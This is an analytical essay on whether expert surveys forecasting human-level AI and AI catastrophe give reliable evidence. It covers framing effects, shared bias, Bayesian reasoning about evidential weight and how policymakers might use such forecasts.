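Suppose each respondent's date for a milestone is off by $b+u_i$ years, where $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $u_i$ is a random error of that respondent's own, averaging zero. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ dates has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Each ESPAI task received around 250 estimates in 2023. If individual random errors are typically 10 years, averaging reduces them to about 0.6 years. Averaging would not remove an error that all respondents share, such as forecasting 5 years too late, however large the sample.

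Averaging can therefore help with disagreement among experts, which accounts for 51% of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave AI a chance above 81% of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a chance below 30%. Averaging may partly cancel their errors, but only if they don't all share the same mistaken view of how progress works.

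Framing experiments don't detect shared errors either. If one question format adds $f_1$ years to everyone's date and another adds $f_2$, the gap between the two groups is

$$(b+f_1)-(b+f_2)=f_1-f_2$$

and the shared error has disappeared. Researchers who always dated a milestone to 2050, whatever the format and however often anyone asked, would pass every test of stability. If the milestone arrived in 2026, they would still have been 24 years out.

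Inconsistent answers can also produce an accurate forecast. If two question formats give dates of 2020 and 2030 for something that arrives in 2025, the average is correct even though the answers depend heavily on the format. Grace and colleagues similarly acknowledge that averages of many noisy predictions are sometimes fairly accurate.

Analysts can correct a steady bias once they know its size and direction. The LEAP and tournament results suggest moving AI forecasts earlier, but ESPAI's 2016 laundry forecasts suggest moving them later. HLMI covers both mathematics and laundry, so it isn't clear which correction applies.

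### From near milestones to distant dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Surveys with one-year deadlines, such as the one analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, will produce resolved forecasts fairly quickly. But even a long record of success with such questions would be little evidence that forecasts reaching to 2047 or 2116 are accurate.

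Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend. Forecasting when HLMI will arrive also requires judging which task AI will master last, and whether the methods behind today's trends will work for it. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and have no special insight into these questions.

Waiting for HLMI is a slow way to find out who was right. Ana, the invented respondent with early dates, gave HLMI an 18% chance of arriving within eight years, and Ben gave it 2%. If it hasn't arrived by then, Ana will have given that outcome an 82% chance and Ben 98%. That result would favour Ben by a factor of only 1.2, although the dates by which they give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving are 60 years apart.

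Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. Suppose one researcher puts the chance within a century at 5% and another at 50%, and each spreads the risk evenly over time. The first forecast implies a 99.5% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 93.3%, so a safe decade is 1.07 times as likely under the first. Checking forecasts of nearer milestones helps little, because the chance of catastrophe also depends on how people control and use AI systems, which a correct forecast of when machines will write essays does not test. When the institute scored its tournament, it found no relation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how large an existential risk they expected.

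## Whether unstable answers show a weak evidential basis

Nobody can yet check forecasts of HLMI or catastrophe against outcomes, so critics often point to how easily survey answers change. Grace and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the aggregate answer to a question is probably not an accurate guide.

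Critics usually want a stronger conclusion, that researchers have little evidence for their opinions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Changes in wording or answer format that should make no difference move the average answer a long way.
2. Such changes would not move the answers of people whose opinions rested on good evidence.
3. So researchers' opinions about HLMI and catastrophe do not rest on good evidence.

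The concession about accuracy doesn't depend on the second premise. In 2023, one answer format put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years and the other put it at 34. These answers are 17 years apart, so at least one must have differed by 8.5 years or more from whatever forecast the evidence supported. We can work this out without knowing when HLMI will arrive.

The second premise is false as it stands, because physicians who had complete survival figures for two treatments still chose differently when the wording changed. A weaker version, that large wording effects are less common among people with good evidence, is much more plausible. The argument then depends on how much less common they are.

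### How much an effect of a given size shows

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. If $W$ means that the evidence is weak, $S$ that it is strong, and $E$ is the effect that the survey found, then

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the effect is equally likely whether or not the evidence is weak, so observing it should not change the odds. If it is 4, observing the effect makes the odds that the evidence is weak four times as high.

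Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI researchers, so the numbers below are invented. They describe the gap between two answer formats in the average chance researchers give a milestone of happening by a given year. The last column is for someone who initially thought weak and strong evidence equally likely.

| Gap between the formats | Chance of this gap if evidence is weak | Chance if evidence is strong | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance that evidence is weak |
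|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to detect | 5% | 15% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Small (under 5 points) | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Medium (5 to 15 points) | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Large (over 15 points) | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |

Learning only that the format had a detectable effect should barely change someone's view of whether the researchers' evidence is weak. On these numbers, a detectable effect would occur 95% of the time with weak evidence and 85% of the time with strong evidence, so the probability of weak evidence rises only from 50% to 53%. Learning that the effect was small should lower that probability below 50%, because weak evidence would produce a larger effect more often than strong evidence would.

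The format gap for HLMI in 2023 was more than 15 points at 20 years, which puts it in the last row. But the result in that row depends heavily on the assumption that well-informed people show effects this large 10% of the time. If the figure is 25%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6 and the chance of weak evidence is 62%. The physicians' 34-point shift is some reason to think that 10% is too low, although they were choosing a treatment rather than estimating anything.

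The gap between tasks and occupations was much larger, about 34 points for 2047, but it may be weaker evidence that the forecasts have a poor basis. Suppose there is an even chance that respondents thought the two questions described different events, and that a gap this large then had a 30% chance of appearing however good their evidence was. If they thought the questions described the same event, the 40% and 10% in the table apply. The overall chance of such a gap is then 35% if their evidence was weak and 20% if it was strong, a ratio of 1.75. So the 17-year gap between formats may be better evidence of how much researchers know than the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations.

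Answering in a hurry could cause both effects, so anyone who had seen one should not be very surprised by the other. Multiplying the two ratios to conclude that weak evidence is seven times as likely as strong evidence would therefore be a mistake.

Changes to a question that made no difference to the answers should count too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave a random half of respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems. The 1,329 answers showed no detectable difference between the groups. This counts only slightly in the researchers' favour, because one more example is a mild change and the question did not ask for a forecast.

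### Unclear questions, little thought or little evidence

A researcher's answer might be unstable because the question was unclear, because she had never thought about it, because she lacks evidence that others have, or because nobody has good evidence. People who speak of a "weak evidential basis" often don't distinguish between these causes. Only the last two are about evidence, and a better questionnaire could fix the first.

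The gaps most likely to come from unclear questions are the one between tasks and occupations and the one between "extremely bad" outcomes and extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misread a question about how much AI progress the past decade would have lost with half as much of some input, such as funding. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. Such confusion doesn't show that people lack evidence, but it can't explain much of the format gap, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI.

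There is good evidence that respondents had given the subject little thought. Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. The survey team also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Yet according to Adamczewski, in the fixed-probabilities format at least 15% of respondents thought HLMI would reach a 50% chance within 7 years, and at least another 15% thought this would take 50 years or more. Many researchers apparently didn't know how far their own dates were from their colleagues', which suggests that they seldom discuss their forecasts.

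If lack of thought causes the format gap, the gap should shrink among people who have thought a lot about timing. About 130 of the people who forecast when HLMI would arrive would be in this group, 65 per format. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 points, the gap would have a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to show whether the gap disappears, but not whether it halves.

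Forecasts from people who thought hard about a question can help show whether they lack evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament lasted for months, and participants could earn money by persuading each other. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it produced little agreement. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risk.

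Lack of thought can't explain this disagreement, so the evidence these people share probably doesn't settle the question, though one side may reason better from it. A follow-up study traced many of the tournament's disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

Unstable answers can't show that no good evidence exists, because people may overlook evidence or use it badly. Showing that requires an argument about the subject being forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer one for extinction. They argue that a risk estimate needs either a record of similar events or a reliable theory, and that asteroid impacts have both. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physical reasoning and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For extinction caused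 by AI, people have tried using records of animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents to estimate the risk, but none indicates whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligent system.

Their argument is strong for extinction but weaker for dates. Researchers can measure computing power, investment and the performance of AI systems, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts these trends as evidence about the near future. It is harder to use the trends to date human-level AI. Grace and colleagues list several explicit models whose median dates are 2052, 2064, later than 2100 and, for one that counts the insights still needed, later than 3000. The models don't all forecast quite the same event, but the choice of model changes the date far more than any change of wording in the survey did.

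### Reasonable probabilities that are easy to move

A probability can be reasonable even when little evidence supports it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but either way it increases the weight, because there is now more evidence.

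Suppose one person has seen a coin tossed 1,000 times, with 500 heads, and another has seen it tossed twice, with one head. Both should put the chance of heads at 50%. Now they watch ten more tosses, all heads. If a person's earlier evidence amounts to $N$ tosses, half of them heads, and $h$ of the next $n$ tosses land heads, a standard Bayesian estimate is

$$\frac{N/2+h}{N+n}$$

The first person moves to 50.5% and the second to 92%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it would stay about the same across a range of new information. Only the first person's 50% is resilient, although neither person has made a mistake.

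Researchers could be in the second person's position. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 may be a sensible estimate given sparse evidence, and a sensible person would revise it a lot after a surprise. A large revision between surveys is therefore compatible with good reasoning from sparse evidence.

Framing effects are another matter, because a new wording is not new evidence about AI. The person who saw two tosses should say 50% however anyone asks her. Low weight leads to framing effects only if something else happens too, for example if respondents take the list of dates as a hint. If a respondent's own evidence has weight $N$ and the hint has weight $m$, and two formats hint at probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, her answers will differ by

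$$\frac{m}{N+m}\,(q_1-q_2)$$

If the hints are 40 points apart, the gap between answers is 16 points when a respondent's own evidence weighs 1.5 times as much as the hint, and 2 points when it weighs 19 times as much. In this model, the size of a framing effect measures the weight of the respondent's evidence. But it doesn't for respondents who know that the dates on the list are arbitrary, or for stubborn people, who ignore every hint whether or not they know anything about the subject.

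Policymakers would like to know how strong the evidence behind a forecast is, as well as the probability it gives. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who distinguish three aspects of confidence in an estimate: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

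The third aspect affects when governments should act. Suppose a costly regulation is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, and the best estimate is 5%. If no likely discovery would change the estimate, governments should drop the idea. If research over the next three years has a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate to 25% and will otherwise lower it to zero, the estimate today is still 5%, but it makes sense to pay for the research and draft the regulation now.

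### The same dispute about moral intuitions

Philosophers have debated a similar inference in ethics. People are more willing to divert a runaway trolley when diverting it is described as saving five workmen than when it is described as killing one, even though the facts are the same. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that such effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody is justified in holding them without support from other beliefs.

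In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that he had not shown how large the effects are. Perceptual beliefs are sometimes wrong too, but we still have good reason to hold most of them. In her view, a moral belief is unreliable only if the framing is likely enough to have determined it, meaning that the person would have reached the opposite judgement if nothing but the framing had changed.

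She estimates that chance by subtracting percentages. If 90% of people call an action right under one framing and 20% do under another, the framing determines 70% of judgements, which is clearly too many. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. When they read first about a buyer he didn't know and last about a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. The order therefore determined about 22% of the judgements, which is below the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as an example of too high a chance of error.

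The 22% is a minimum. Different people read the stories in each order, so the experiment can't detect people who would have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. As many as 34 people in 100 could have switched one way and 12 the other, which would still give a difference of 22 but make the true figure 46%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make this objection to earlier studies in general and test the same people under different framings. They report that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

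ESPAI has the same limitation wherever different people answered the two versions. If asked both versions, at least about 4% of researchers would have contradicted themselves on the general and control questions about catastrophe, 10% on the two formats of the question about retail salespeople, and 34% on the questions about tasks and occupations, if those describe the same event. These minimums are all below 45%, but the true shares could be much higher.

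Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing seldom changes which moral intuition people have, it can change how strong the intuition is, and that this is a problem in its own right. His point applies more strongly to forecasts, which are probabilities rather than verdicts of right and wrong. Someone who moves from 20% to 45% still thinks HLMI is unlikely by the date in question, so Demaree-Cotton's method would count this as no change, but the difference matters a great deal for most purposes.

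The best lesson from the dispute is to test individual claims rather than accept or reject a whole survey. The claim that HLMI is more likely than not by 2047 fails because it holds in only one of the two answer formats. The claim that the median researcher gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing something as bad as extinction held for all four wordings in 2023, though asking for odds instead of percentages might still overturn it.

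### Unreliable levels, steadier comparisons

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will still show whether someone has lost weight. In the same way, a survey format may give the wrong date for HLMI and still show whether the date has moved. Suppose each format multiplies the wait $M$ that researchers really expect by some constant $k$. The constant then disappears when we compare two surveys:

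$$\frac{k\,M_{2023}}{k\,M_{2022}}=\frac{M_{2023}}{M_{2022}}$$

If opinion really moved, the wait should have fallen by a similar proportion in both formats. The published test covers only the fixed-probabilities format, where the fall was highly significant. For the fixed-years format, the published figures give a minimum for the fall. Grace and colleagues note that this format's 2023 wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 wait of 37 years. The combined curve averages the two formats, so its median lies between theirs. Since the fixed-years format gave the later dates in 2022, its wait that year must have been at least 37 years, and it fell by at least 3 years.

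Since 1.2 years passed between the surveys, this guarantees only that the calendar date shifted by at least about two years. The real shift was probably larger. If the formats differed by the same factor in 2022 as in 2023, the fixed-years wait would have fallen from about 52 years to 34. Running the published test on the fixed-years answers too would settle this.

Other comparisons have also been consistent. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the direction of change is robust across definitions of human-level AI, but the dates are not.

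The scale analogy fails if the error changes between weighings. Before ChatGPT, "every task" may have made respondents think of a mixture of robots, games and image recognition, and afterwards mostly of chatbots. The format or wording would then affect answers differently in each survey, and that difference would account for part of the apparent shift in forecasts.

Consistent comparisons can also be wrong. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. If the new results in mathematics survive review, that gap was far too long. Consistent comparisons are good evidence of how researchers' opinions have changed, but much weaker evidence about AI itself.

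### What policymakers could do with the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor are the most critical. They call it "misinformative" to survey researchers and present the aggregate numbers, and think policymakers should ignore the results. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as help for private decisions. Their concern is government restrictions on people's freedom, which a liberal democracy must be able to explain. A number produced without a method doesn't explain a restriction, and neither does an average of many such numbers.

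Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't replace an explanation. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, that forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They say it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect this error with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

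Those figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events. By a rough calculation, if both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true chance below 1%. A tournament on rare events could therefore reveal the habit. It would not answer their more basic objection that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

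Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use some AI forecasts, such as forecasts of economic effects and of performance on realistic tasks, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their case against using the numbers is therefore strongest for the catastrophe questions. It also applies to some extent to HLMI dates, because they doubt that forecasts of human-level AI have a clear enough target.

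Grace and colleagues regard the survey as "one important piece of the puzzle". They would combine it with trends in AI progress, records of similar events, economic models and professional forecasters' predictions. A noisy source can contribute to the combined forecast without dominating it. If a trend model gives 2035 with a typical error of 20 years, and the survey gives 2047 with a typical error of 40, the standard method weights each by one over its squared error. The survey then gets a fifth of the weight, and the combined date is 2037. But nobody knows the real errors, and if researchers base their answers on the same trends, the survey should get less than a fifth of the weight.

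Adamczewski would keep the numbers but change how people report them. He advises against reporting only the year by which the chance reaches 50%. He would instead report the years by which his pooled forecast reaches 20% and 80% (2048 and 2103), together with the range of opinion. For 2048, a quarter of experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. He has very high confidence that showing this range is an improvement, but only moderate confidence in pooling answers about tasks with answers about occupations.

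Reporting a range is better than reporting 2047 alone, but it does not remove the effect of wording. Pooling mixes each person's doubt, the disagreement between people and the difference between the questions, so a reader can't see how much of the spread a clearer question would eliminate. Publishing the result for each wording next to the pooled range would solve this.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, proposes using forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The report recommends doing the same for AI and setting triggers for reconsidering the plans, such as AI systems independently completing weeks-long software projects. This works well for preparation that costs little, but planners still have to judge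 probabilities when deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how much to spend on each.

The report also points out that a 20% chance of an event does not tell a government whether a given policy would change that chance. If a policy costs $C$, a catastrophe would do harm $L$, and the policy lowers the chance of one by $\Delta p$, then a government that goes by expected costs should adopt it if

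$$\Delta p\times L>C$$

ESPAI asks about the chance of catastrophe but not about $\Delta p$, the amount by which a policy would reduce it. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If it costs a ten-thousandth as much as a catastrophe would, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%. The average answers to the four ESPAI questions ranged from 9% to 19.4%, all above that threshold, so the wording makes no difference to the decision. If the policy costs a hundredth as much as a catastrophe, the risk has to be above 10%. The wording then matters to a policymaker because the averages fall on both sides of the threshold. The general question, with an average of 16.2%, favours the policy, and the five-outcome question, with 9%, counts against it.

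### Whether weak evidence favours low risk or late dates

People who distrust the survey sometimes conclude that AI is probably safe or far off. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite say this, but they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and so they set aside possible reasons why the risk might be underestimated. That principle is about when governments may limit freedom, and it would hold even if the true risk were high. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

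They do give reasons for thinking that the estimates are too high, chiefly that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. ESPAI's answers fit this but don't confirm it. Grace and colleagues report that on the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little, but worry may have led the first group to the subject.

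When we discard an unreliable estimate, we should go back to what we had reason to believe without it, rather than assume the risk is zero. That could be a risk of 0.1% or 20%, depending on our other evidence. Someone with no other evidence has no neutral number to fall back on, because an even split between the options gives a different probability depending on how many options the question lists.

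Doubt about one's own reasoning often raises very low estimates. Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original estimate. The same doubt lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90% risk but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 48%.

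Weaker evidence about a date should widen the forecast. The table compares two invented log-normal forecasts. Both give a 50% chance that the event happens within 24 years, but the second spreads the probability over a wider range of dates.

| | Narrower forecast | Wider forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the probability | 12 to 47 years | 9 to 66 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 6% | 15% |
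| Chance of taking more than 100 years | 8% | 17% |

Someone who switches to the wider forecast because she decides the evidence is weaker than she thought should consider a long wait more likely, but she should also more than double her estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives within five years. To conclude that HLMI is probably far away, she would need another reason, such as a record of similar technologies taking longer than their developers expected.
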